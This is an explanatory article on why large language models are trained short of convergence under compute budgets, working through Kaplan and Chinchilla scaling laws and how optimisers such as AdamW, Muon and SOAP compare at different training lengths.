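# Stopping Training Before Convergence: Why Compute Limits Make It Normal for Large Models, and How It Affects Comparisons of Optimisers

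## What it means to stop training early

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, a little at a time, to improve its predictions. The network has converged when more training of the same kind no longer improves it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, almost always stop well before then because of the cost. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues argued in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a developer with a fixed amount of computing gets the best results by training a very large model and stopping "significantly short of convergence". Later work has revised how large that model should be, but developers still stop early.

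Stopping early matters for research on optimisers, the rules for updating a model based on its errors. Developers who stop before convergence need the optimiser that produces the best model with the available compute, and it matters little to them which would produce the best model eventually. The best choice can depend on the length of the run.

### Models, tokens and compute

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, most of them arranged in matrices. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures the model's error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. At a loss of 2.94 nats, the model is about as uncertain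 as if it were choosing evenly among 19 tokens. Training loss is the loss on the text used for training, while validation loss and test loss are losses on text held back from training.

Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of text and calculates the loss and its gradient. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. The optimiser uses the gradient to update the parameters. The batch size is the number of tokens in a step; Kaplan and colleagues mostly used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 524,000 tokens. The training length in tokens, also called the horizon, is the batch size times the number of steps.

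The cost of a run follows from the arithmetic. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to get the gradient takes about twice as many again. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues exclude from N the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors. They also drop a context-length term that is small in wide models. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Because compute is proportional to N × D, a developer who doubles the model's size on a fixed compute budget must halve the number of training tokens.

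Hyperparameters are settings that have to be chosen before training. One of them, the learning rate, scales the size of each update and normally follows a schedule during the run. Kaplan and colleagues raised it steadily for 3,000 steps and then lowered it to zero along a cosine curve. The more recent warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the rate constant for most of the run. In *Muown* (2026), a paper on a variant of the optimiser Muon, the rate rises over the first 2% of training and falls over the last 20%. At that paper's batch size of 524,000 tokens, a run of 20 billion tokens has about 38,000 steps, and the rate falls during the last 7,600 or so. Under either schedule, the developer has to choose the run's end point before the rate starts to fall. Weight decay, another hyperparameter, shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step.

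### Four optimisers

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest rule:

w ← w − η g

The parameters w move against the gradient g of the current batch, scaled by the learning rate η, so parameters with small gradients hardly move compared with those whose gradients are large.

AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, evens this out:

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε) − η λ w

In this formula, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives each parameter its own step size, so that one with persistently small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. The last term is the weight decay, with strength λ. The full rule also corrects m and v in the first steps, since both averages start at zero. Each average has a coefficient β and covers roughly the last 1/(1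 − β) steps. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, used 0.9 for m and 0.98 for v in a tuned AdamW configuration for a small model, so the averages covered about ten and fifty steps.

Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Muon* (2024), treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a single object:

W ← W − η s Orth(B) − η λ W

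B is a running sum of recent gradients for the matrix W, with older ones counting for less, and s is a scale factor that depends on the matrix's shape. Any matrix breaks down into a set of directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Orth keeps the directions and sets every nonzero strength to one, so the update moves the weights as much along the gradient's weak directions as along its strong ones. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) compares SGD with a version of Muon that has no momentum or weight decay, so the two rules differ only in Orth. Standard implementations approximate Orth with five rounds of matrix multiplication, known as Newton–Schulz iterations, which bring the strengths close to one.

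Muon applies only to the matrices in a network's hidden layers. For biases and embeddings, the *Muon* documentation in PyTorch, a widely used software library, recommends a standard method such as AdamW. Muon has moved from research into production. *MeqMuon* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 among the large models that developers have trained with it.

SOAP (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) builds on an older optimiser, Shampoo, which keeps two extra matrices for each weight matrix. One records how the gradient's rows vary together, and the other records how its columns do. SOAP derives new axes from these two matrices, rotates the gradient onto them, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back. Without the rotation, SOAP would be Adam. Because the axes change slowly, SOAP recomputes them only occasionally (every ten steps in the paper's main comparison),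 but it updates Adam's average of squared gradients at every step. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo are matrix-preconditioned optimisers because they transform a weight matrix's gradient as a whole, whereas AdamW rescales it entry by entry.

### Two uses of "early stopping"

In much of machine learning, early stopping is a guard against overfitting. A model trained for many passes over a small dataset eventually starts to memorise it. The training loss keeps falling, but the validation loss starts to rise. Because more training would make the model worse, the experimenter stops the run and keeps the checkpoint, or saved copy, with the lowest validation loss.

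Developers of large models usually stop training because they have used up their compute budget. The validation loss is still falling and more training would improve the model, but they have judged that the extra compute would be more useful elsewhere, for instance in training a larger model.

Kaplan and colleagues deal with both cases in one paper. Their formula for loss as a function of dataset size describes large models trained on limited data "with early stopping" to guard against overfitting. Their formula for loss as a function of compute assumes plentiful data and runs that end short of convergence. "Stopping early" can therefore describe a model that needs more data or one that needs more compute. In the pretraining of large language models, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text, a run nearly always ends because its compute budget is used up. Such a run usually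 goes to plan, with its learning rate lowered on schedule, and is early only in the sense that the model has not converged.

### Three senses of "undertrained"

"Undertrained" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a model has not converged, that it has trained for less than the compute-optimal length, or that someone stopped its run before the planned end. The compute-optimal length is the number of training tokens that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute when model size can vary. A common estimate is 20 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla ratio, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, expresses a run's length as a multiple of that estimate.

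Take a model with 1 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues fitted a formula to the final losses of models that they had trained with AdamW:

loss ≈ 21.43 / N^0.1555 + 276.4 / D^0.2804 + 1.732

The middle term shrinks to zero as D grows without limit, leaving the converged loss, which is about 2.59 nats for a model of this size. For each finished run, the middle term is therefore the gap between its final loss and the converged loss that results from limited training.

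| Run of a 1-billion-parameter model | Chinchilla ratio | Compute (operations) | Nats above converged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion tokens, finished | 0.25× | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.53 |
| 20 billion tokens, finished | 1× | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.36 |
| 200 billion tokens, finished | 10× | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.19 |
| planned for 200 billion, halted at 20 billion | 1× when halted | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | outside the formula |

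None of the four models has converged, but only the one trained on 5 billion tokens stopped short of the compute-optimal length. The halted run has used as many tokens as the finished 20-billion-token run, but its learning rate is still near the peak because its schedule was made for 200 billion. The formula describes finished runs, so it does not apply to this one. Wen and colleagues advise against comparing optimisers on intermediate checkpoints like this one, because the ranking of two optimisers can flip as the learning rate falls.

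The run of 200 billion tokens uses ten times the compute-optimal number. It is overtrained in the sense that a larger model trained on fewer tokens would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. The model is still improving, though, and training to 400 billion tokens would lower its loss by roughly another 0.03 nats. By the same formula, halving the distance to the converged loss takes about twelve times as many tokens, and coming within 0.05 nats of it would take about 22 trillion, more than a thousand times the compute-optimal number.

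These figures are rough. Wen and colleagues fitted their formula to runs of one to eight times the compute-optimal length, so the entry for 5 billion tokens is an extrapolation, the entry for 200 billion is a slight one, and the converged loss is a very long one. Their separate formula for Muon gives a converged loss of 2.49 for the same model, 0.1 nats lower, although the two formulas differ by only 0.02 nats at 20 billion tokens. The distances in the table could easily be wrong by 0.1 nats, but even then the 200-billion-token model would be short of convergence.

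### Why convergence is hard to see

Convergence is difficult to read off a graph of the loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that, after an initial phase, the loss approaches its limit as a power law in the number of steps. Such a curve keeps flattening but never stops falling, so researchers infer the converged loss by extrapolation.

The learning-rate schedule can also make a run look converged when it isn't. In the formulas for SGD, AdamW and Muon, the learning rate η multiplies every change to the parameters, including weight decay. As η goes to zero, the parameters and the loss stop changing, even if more training could have lowered the loss further. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant wrote in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) that the flattening under a decaying schedule "will give the appearance of convergence". A run of 5 billion tokens and a run of 200 billion can both end with a flat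 loss curve, at quite different distances from the converged loss.

Automatic stopping rules can also end a run before the model has converged. Ivgi and colleagues trained a series of small language models and stopped each run once the validation loss had not fallen for 1,500 steps in a row. This number of steps is known as the patience. Several models stopped at a higher loss than the trend across the other sizes predicted. When they raised the patience, the loss fell considerably further and settled at the predicted value. For their largest model, a version of BERT-Base with 85 million parameters, they raised the patience to 7,500 steps. Its loss levelled off for long stretches and then improved again, and its final loss was still slightly above the trend, so they suspected that it had not converged even then.

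Results from elsewhere support the suspicion. Ivgi and colleagues also trained a BERT-Base with a different way of masking words for about 250,000 steps, and it scored 79 on the reading-comprehension test SQuAD 2.0. The inventors of that method had reported 81.4 after a million steps and 83.3 after a further 1.4 million. The inventors' additional training text may explain some of the gap between 79 and 81.4, but the later gain came with more steps. A report of training "until convergence" therefore means little without the schedule and the stopping rule.

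### Training loss, test loss and speed

When a model sees each token only once, the loss on each new batch, measured before the update, reflects performance on unseen data, and memorising earlier batches does not lower it. Training loss and test loss therefore stay close, apart from a roughly constant offset if the test text comes from a different kind of source.

Repeating the data a few times does not seem to cause overfitting. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to near convergence on a dataset of about 22 billion tokens and saw no overfitting, except possibly in the very largest. Their standard run of 250,000 steps amounts to about six passes over that dataset. Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimisers and found that training and validation loss followed roughly the same trend for all of them.

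Older research on optimisers often used many passes, or epochs, over a small dataset. Two optimisers could then reach the same low training loss but perform differently on new data. Researchers designed some methods to address this difference; Wen and colleagues cite a 2019 blend of Adam and SGD meant to improve performance on unseen examples. If training and test loss move together, little of this difference remains, and optimisers can be compared by how low each gets the loss within the compute budget.

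The token multiplier is a convenient measure of an optimiser's advantage over a baseline. It is the number of tokens the baseline needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimiser needs. If an optimiser had a multiplier of 1.3 over AdamW at every training length, then by the AdamW formula it would lower the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model by about 0.025 nats at 20 billion tokens and by about 0.013 nats at 200 billion. This reduction in loss would keep shrinking towards zero as the model neared convergence. A real optimiser's multiplier may change with training length, in which case a measurement at one length is a poor guide to another.

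## Why a fixed compute budget favours stopping early

Each further step of training lowers the loss by less, whereas extra parameters would lower the loss the model converges to. On a fixed compute budget, training a larger model and stopping before convergence therefore gives a lower loss than training a smaller one to convergence. This argument is older than large language models, but scaling laws, formulas fitted to the losses of many training runs, add an estimate of how far before convergence to stop.

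### Optimisation error when time is short

*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) splits a model's excess error, the amount by which its expected error on new data exceeds the lowest possible, into three parts. Approximation error arises because no model in the chosen family exactly matches the ideal predictor. Estimation error arises because the learner has only a finite sample to fit. Optimisation error arises because training stops before reaching the best fit to that sample.

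A larger family of models lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error, and a tighter fit lowers the optimisation error. All three take computing time. If the examples run out first, which Bottou and Bousquet call small-scale learning, the learner has time to reduce the optimisation error to almost nothing. If time runs out first, which they call large-scale learning, perfecting the fit to one set of examples leaves less time to process more of them. The error on the sample only approximates the error on new data, so there is little point in minimising the sample error to many decimal places.

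The best balance depends on the algorithm, and Bottou and Bousquet compared four. Gradient descent computes the gradient over all n examples before each update, while their version of SGD updates after every example. The other two are second-order variants of these, which multiply the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss curves around its minimum. The times below leave out constant factors.

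| Algorithm | Time to fit the sample to within ρ of the best fit | Time to bring the error on new data within about ε of the family's best |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | n d κ log(1/ρ) | d² κ (1/ε)^(1/r) log²(1/ε) |
| Second-order gradient descent | (d² + n d) log log(1/ρ) | d² (1/ε)^(1/r) log(1/ε) log log(1/ε) |
| SGD | d ν κ² / ρ | d ν κ² / ε |
| Second-order SGD | d² ν / ρ | d² ν / ε |

Here d is the number of parameters, κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, and ν reflects the noise in single-example gradients. The exponent r, between ½ and 1, describes how fast the estimation error falls as the sample grows.

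SGD is a very poor optimiser. To make the fit a thousand times tighter, from ρ = 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, gradient descent needs about twice as many iterations and SGD about a thousand times as many. But SGD can be faster at reaching a given error on new data. With r = ½, halving ε takes gradient descent more than four times as long but SGD only twice as long. SGD's time does not depend on n, so it gains from a large supply of examples without having to process all of them at each update. The advantage is smaller when r = 1, because the powers of ε are then equal and the comparison depends on logarithms and on the constants d, κ and ν, which Bottou and Bousquet stress are very important in practice. Second-order information replaces SGD's factor κ² with d but does not change the dependence on ε.

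These are upper bounds for models that are linear in their parameters and have a convex loss, so they do not carry over directly to neural networks. Bottou and Bousquet also kept the family of models fixed, so their analysis does not cover the choice between a larger model and a longer run.

### Ten percent above the converged loss

Kaplan and colleagues worked out that choice for language models. For training on plentiful data, they fitted the loss with the formula

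L(N, S) = (Nc / N)^αN + (Sc / S)^αS

S is the number of steps that training would have needed with a very large batch. The size term, (Nc / N)^αN, is the converged loss of a model with N parameters. The step term, (Sc / S)^αS, is the extra loss from stopping after S steps. The fitted constants are Nc ≈ 6.5 × 10¹³, Sc ≈ 2,100, αN ≈ 0.077 and αS ≈ 0.76.

The compute is C = 6NBS, where B is the batch size in tokens. Suppose first that C and B are fixed. If the developer makes the model 1% larger, the run has to be about 1% shorter. The size term then falls by 0.077% of its value and the step term rises by 0.76% of its value. Enlarging the model pays as long as the fall is greater than the rise in nats. At the best size they cancel:

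αN × size term = αS × step term

and therefore

step term / size term = αN / αS = 0.077 / 0.76 ≈ 0.10

The size term is the converged loss, so the best place to stop is about 10% above it. This percentage does not depend on C, Nc or Sc, so it is the same for every budget. Kaplan and colleagues' full derivation lets the batch size vary, because the most efficient batch grows as the loss falls. It gives the same result because, at the best model size, a small change in N leaves the loss unchanged, and therefore the batch size too.

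The percentage is small because the two terms shrink at different rates. Doubling the number of steps removes 41% of the step term, while doubling the number of parameters removes only 5% of the size term. Training for longer is therefore the better use of compute until the step term is about a tenth of the size term, after which adding parameters reduces the loss more for the same compute. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula gives a converged loss of 2.35 nats. A compute-efficient run would stop at 2.59 nats, after about 14,000 adjusted steps, whereas getting within 2% of the converged loss would take about 118,000.

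Kaplan and colleagues took 2% as an estimate of how close to convergence researchers usually trained, and compared the two policies at equal final loss. Let f be the fraction by which a run ends above its converged loss. The converged loss is then L / (1 + f), so the model that stops at 10% can have a higher share of its loss in the step term, and it needs a lower converged loss and more parameters:

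parameters: (1.10 / 1.02)^(1/αN) ≈ 2.7 times as many

The step term is f / (1 + f) of the final loss, which is 1/11 at 10% and 1/51 at 2%:

steps: (11 / 51)^(1/αS) ≈ 0.13 times as many

Both runs end at the same loss, so they have the same efficient batch size, and the compute ratio is the product of the parameter ratio and the step ratio, about 0.35. Kaplan and colleagues report 7.7 times fewer updates, 2.7 times more parameters and 65% less compute. The 7.7 comes from rounding the step ratio to 0.13, and without rounding it is 7.5.

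A developer can miss the 10% target somewhat without using much more compute. In the same appendix, Kaplan and colleagues calculate that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size can reach the same loss with at most 20% more compute. By their formula, the smallest model in that range would end about 6% above its converged loss and the largest about 17% above. The extra compute grows quickly near convergence, and training to within 2% takes almost three times as much compute as stopping at 10%.

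### The calculation with an irreducible loss

In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a large enough model with enough training would reach a loss of zero, which is impossible because even a perfect predictor could not always know the next word. They also found that their formulas contradict each other at around 10⁴ petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ operations, where the predicted loss of a compute-efficient run drops below what their formula for dataset size allows for so few tokens. They estimated that this scale could be off by a factor of ten either way.

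Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a constant to the power law, the irreducible loss, and fitted it to models of images, video and mathematics problems. They could not yet get a meaningful estimate of the constant for language. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated one with the formula

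L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The size term A / N^α corresponds to Bottou and Bousquet's approximation error. The data term B / D^β combines their estimation and optimisation errors, which are hard to separate when the model sees each token once. The data term is the distance from the converged loss, as in Wen and colleagues' formula, which has the same form.

At fixed compute, the same balancing argument gives

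data term / size term = α / β

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the fit and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The ratio α / β is then 0.95, so in a compute-optimal run, stopping early adds nearly as much loss as having a finite model. These two additions make up the reducible loss, the part above E, so stopping early accounts for nearly half of it, compared with about 9% in Kaplan and colleagues' formula.

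Hoffmann and colleagues' best-known model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size and training length, the refitted formula gives:

size term = 482.01 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 = 482.01 / 5,915 ≈ 0.0815

data term = 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 2085.43 / 27,737 ≈ 0.0752

converged loss = 1.8172 + 0.0815 = 1.8987

distance = 0.0752 / 1.8987 ≈ 4.0%

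The table also includes a small compute-optimal model and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Size term | Data term | Converged loss | Final loss | Above converged loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.174 | 2.530 | 16.4% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.899 | 1.974 | 4.0% |
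| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.1733 | 0.0316 | 1.990 | 2.022 | 1.6% |

The best percentage now varies with scale, because the size and data terms shrink as the budget grows but E does not. A compute-optimal run therefore ends proportionally closer to its converged loss when the model is large. Training closer to convergence still takes much more compute. Halving the 70-billion-parameter model's distance from convergence would take 6.7 times as many tokens, or about 9.3 trillion.

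A model closer to convergence is also not necessarily better. The 8-billion-parameter model ends much nearer its converged loss than the 70-billion-parameter one and uses 22% more compute, yet its final loss is higher. According to the formula, further training could never bring it level with the larger model, because its converged loss of 1.990 is above the 1.974 at which the larger model stopped.

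### How far to trust the percentages

These distances are extrapolated from a fitted formula. The runs behind the formula had at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and nobody has trained either large model to convergence to check. Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the formula to 240 data points that they reconstructed from a published figure. Their standard error is 0.03 nats for E and more than half of the estimate for B, which sets the scale of the data term. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, their fit is compatible with a best ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

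The percentages are sensitive to the fitted constants. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original values (E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849), the 70-billion-parameter model ends 8.0% above its converged loss and the 8-billion-parameter model 3.9% above. Both figures are at least twice those from the refit, although the order is the same. They differ because the program that fitted the original constants stopped before it had converged. Stopping early had no benefit there, because fitting five constants to a few hundred points is small-scale learning in Bottou and Bousquet's sense, where data are scarce and compute is plentiful.

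The shape of the formula is another source of error. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that adding separate size and data terms misjudges the loss by up to several percent when model size and training length are badly out of proportion. An 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens is such a case, and an error of that size would be larger than the 1.6% itself. They propose

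L(N, D) = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Videau and colleagues found that increasing N and D together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains, which requires k below 1. On one large set of runs, their formula cut the average error in predicting longer runs from 1.98% to 0.88%.

The new exponent changes the size of the gap but not the reason for it. Minimising the loss at fixed compute still gives a ratio of α / β between the two terms inside the bracket, though the constants are refitted. The reducible loss of a compute-optimal run is then (1 + α / β)^k times what it would be at convergence. That factor is greater than one for every positive k, so the best run still ends short of convergence, and this general conclusion is much more reliable than any of the percentages.

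### Limited data and the cost of use

All these formulas describe training on an ample supply of fresh text. If the text runs out before the compute does, the problem moves towards small-scale learning, and the developer should train for longer on what there is. Kaplan and colleagues derived a lower bound for the step at which a data-limited run should stop:

S_stop ≳ Sc / [L(N, D) − L(N, ∞)]^(1/αS)

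L(N, D) is the best test loss the model can reach on a dataset of D tokens, and L(N, ∞) is its converged loss with unlimited fresh data. For a model with 1 billion parameters and a dataset of 22 billion tokens, the fits put the difference between these losses at about 0.05 nats and the bound on the stopping step at about 107,000 adjusted steps. With plentiful data and limited compute, training of the same model should stop after about 14,000 adjusted steps. Scarce data therefore makes it worth training for longer, up to the step at which the test loss stops falling. Even then, the model's loss may be well above L(N, ∞), because repeated text is less useful than fresh data.

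The calculation also includes only training compute. A developer who expects heavy use of the finished model has a reason to make it smaller and train it for longer, which again moves the stopping point closer to convergence. By the refitted formula, a model with 34 billion parameters could match the final loss of the 8-billion-parameter model in the table after about 640 billion tokens, using less than a fifth of the training compute. Once in use, however, it would need about four times as much compute per token.

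### A different optimiser

Kaplan and colleagues trained all but their largest models with Adam, and their step term describes how fast Adam lowers the loss. A faster optimiser would change that term, and the effect on the stopping point would depend on whether the optimiser changed only the constants in the formula or the exponents as well.

Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimisers, for 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. They fitted the constants and exponents to the AdamW runs and then gave each of the other optimisers two factors of its own:

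L = E + A / (ρN × N)^α + B / (ρD × D)^β

An optimiser with ρD = 2 makes each token count for two, so when ρN is 1, ρD is the token multiplier. Volkova and colleagues found that ρN was close to 1 throughout. In one family of models, they found that ρD was 2.1 with Muon and 2.6 with SOAP. In another family, which also used a different dataset, it was 1.4 with Muon and 1.75 with SOAP.

If the exponents are shared, the best ratio of data term to size term is still α / β. A compute-optimal model of a given size then stops at the same distance from convergence, but needs fewer tokens to get there. With a fixed budget, the developer would use part of the freed compute to train a larger model. Using Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents, an optimiser with ρD = 2 makes the best model about 1.4 times larger and reduces its training tokens by a factor of about 1.4, which halves the best number of tokens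 per parameter. This assumes that a step takes the same amount of compute with either optimiser. When Volkova and colleagues replaced tokens with running time on their own hardware, SOAP's factor fell from 2.6 to 1.4 and Muon's from 2.1 to 1.0, although Muon's size factor rose to 1.2. They caution that these figures depend heavily on the implementation.

Fitting separate exponents for each optimiser would also change how far from convergence it is best to stop. In Wen and colleagues' separate formulas, α / β is 0.55 for AdamW and 0.90 for Muon, so a compute-optimal Muon run would stop with a much larger data term, relative to its size term, than an AdamW run would. Volkova and colleagues argue that such fits are too unstable for this kind of comparison. In their own separate fit for AdamW, the constant A was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. The uncertainty is this large because a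 change in A can offset a change in α with almost no effect on the predicted losses. Wen and colleagues' fits also predict that Muon will have a higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and a Chinchilla ratio of 1, but only by about 0.002 nats, which is smaller than the typical error of either fit.

Shared exponents make the fits more stable, and they more than halved the error when Volkova and colleagues predicted the 1.5-billion-parameter models from smaller ones. This does not prove that the exponents are equal. Volkova and colleagues justify their formula by analysing a simple quadratic problem, in which accelerated gradient descent has a larger exponent than ordinary gradient descent. They need an extra assumption to turn this difference into a constant factor.

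Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the exponent for model size varied with the optimiser in another simplified setting, a regression on fixed random features. On data with a spectrum similar to that of natural language, the exponent was 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and 0.12 for gradient descent. If the data exponent stayed the same, a larger size exponent would move the best stopping point further from convergence. Ramani and Jain argue that the effect is not only a matter of speed. But they stopped all three methods after 2,000 steps, and in a linear regression all three would eventually reach the same minimum training loss, so at least part of the gap probably comes from the early stop. They leave open whether the effect also occurs in large language models.

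## Experiments on model size against training length

Researchers estimate the best stopping point by training models of many sizes for different lengths of time. The two best-known sets of experiments led to very different estimates. DeepMind spent about 5.8 × 10²³ operations on its language model Gopher. For that budget, Kaplan and colleagues' formulas put the best model at 500 to 800 billion parameters, depending on the batch size, trained on at most 200 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 67 billion parameters, trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. In later experiments, researchers traced much of the gap to the optimiser's settings.

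### Larger models, hardly any more steps

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Most runs had the same batch size and schedule. They used losses from throughout each run, so one run per model covered many compute budgets. For each budget, they looked for the model with the lowest loss after using that much compute, then corrected for the batch size.

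The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. Larger batches accounted for nearly all the growth in tokens, so the number of steps grew only as compute to the power 0.03. With ten times the compute, a developer following these results would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens, but only 7% more steps.

A model stopped early might have weaknesses that do not show up in its loss on the training distribution. To check, Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, for converged models of several sizes and for one large model at successive points in its training. The loss on these other texts depended almost entirely on the loss on the training distribution, regardless of whether a small converged model or a large unconverged one had reached that loss.

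### Train large, then compress

Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Train Large, Then Compress*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring running time. They trained English–French translation models and versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in masked words. The RoBERTa models had 3 to 24 layers and were trained on about 3.4 billion words. Larger models took longer per step but usually reached a given validation loss sooner because they needed far fewer steps. This advantage disappeared at the largest sizes, where a six-layer translation model of width 2,048 improved more per step than one of width 1,024 but less per hour.

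Comparing models by running time can favour large ones, because a small model may leave part of the hardware idle. In *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models*, Aßenmacher, Schulze and Heumann (2021) doubled a small model from 3.5 to 7.1 million parameters, but its training time rose only from about 11,800 to 14,400 seconds. The larger model had the lower loss at every point they measured, but it also performed far more operations per second. Idle hardware cannot explain the whole effect, because larger models still trained faster when Li and colleagues plotted some of their runs against operations.

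A large model needs more memory and computation to run, so Li and colleagues proposed compressing it after training. They trained RoBERTa models of different sizes for a million seconds each (about eleven and a half days) and fine-tuned them on two language-understanding tasks. They then compressed the models by either storing each weight in fewer bits or setting the smallest weights to zero. For most memory budgets, a heavily compressed large model was more accurate than a lightly compressed small one.

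The large models in this comparison were also further from convergence, which might have made them easy to compress. Li and colleagues tested this by taking checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, fine-tuning them and reducing their weights to four bits. The lower precision reduced accuracy by about the same amount at every stage, but by much more in small models than in large ones. The large models were therefore easier to compress because of their size, and stopping their training early did not make them compress less well.

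### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and varied the length of the learning-rate schedule along with the length of the run. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and training tokens in three ways. In the most direct, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. Each model trained on as many tokens as the budget allowed, and its learning-rate schedule ended when training did. At each budget, final loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, with models that are too small on one side and models trained on too few tokens on the other.

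They also used the training curves to find the lowest loss at each level of compute, and fitted the formula with separate terms for model size and data. The exponents below show how the best model size and the best number of tokens grow with compute.

| Method | Model size | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss along the training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed compute budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
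| Fitted formula with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Because both exponents are near one half, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale. The method based on training curves gave 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205 billion for one with 10 billion, which is the source of the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The original fitted formula was the outlier, giving a model of only 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, or about 60 tokens per parameter.

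Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction at full scale. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has a quarter as many parameters, on more than four times as many tokens, using the same compute by their count. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

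This was a single pair of runs, and the two models differed in other ways. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with AdamW instead of the Adam used for Gopher, changed the tokeniser, and kept a more precise copy of the weights. In their separate comparison of the optimisers, AdamW only overtook Adam about 80% of the way through the schedule but gave a notably better final model. Part of Chinchilla's advantage may therefore come from the optimiser. They also ran a smaller test, at 10²¹ operations, of the model sizes that the two scaling laws recommend, and the smaller model, trained on more tokens, again did clearly better.

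Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the large models of the time were "significantly undertrained", meaning that they had trained for less than the compute-optimal length. GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, had about 1.7 training tokens per parameter, and Gopher about 1.1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes such models as too large for their token budget. Training a model of Gopher's size for the compute-optimal length would have taken 5.9 trillion tokens and 17 times the compute used for Gopher. For GPT-3's compute budget, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

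Chinchilla had not converged either. By the refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, Gopher ended about 7% above its converged loss and Chinchilla about 4% above. The formula also predicts that with unlimited training Gopher would have reached the lower loss, 1.87 nats against Chinchilla's 1.90. Hoffmann and colleagues explicitly agreed with Kaplan and colleagues that a large model should not be trained to its lowest possible loss, and disputed only how early to stop.

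### Why the two laws differ

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had biased Kaplan and colleagues' results. Kaplan and colleagues had set the schedule for about 130 billion tokens in every run, so a model that had seen 5 billion tokens still had a learning rate near the peak. Its loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule set for 5 billion tokens, which made short runs look worse than they were. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the bias to unconverged runs, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Hoffmann and colleagues did not train their models to convergence either.

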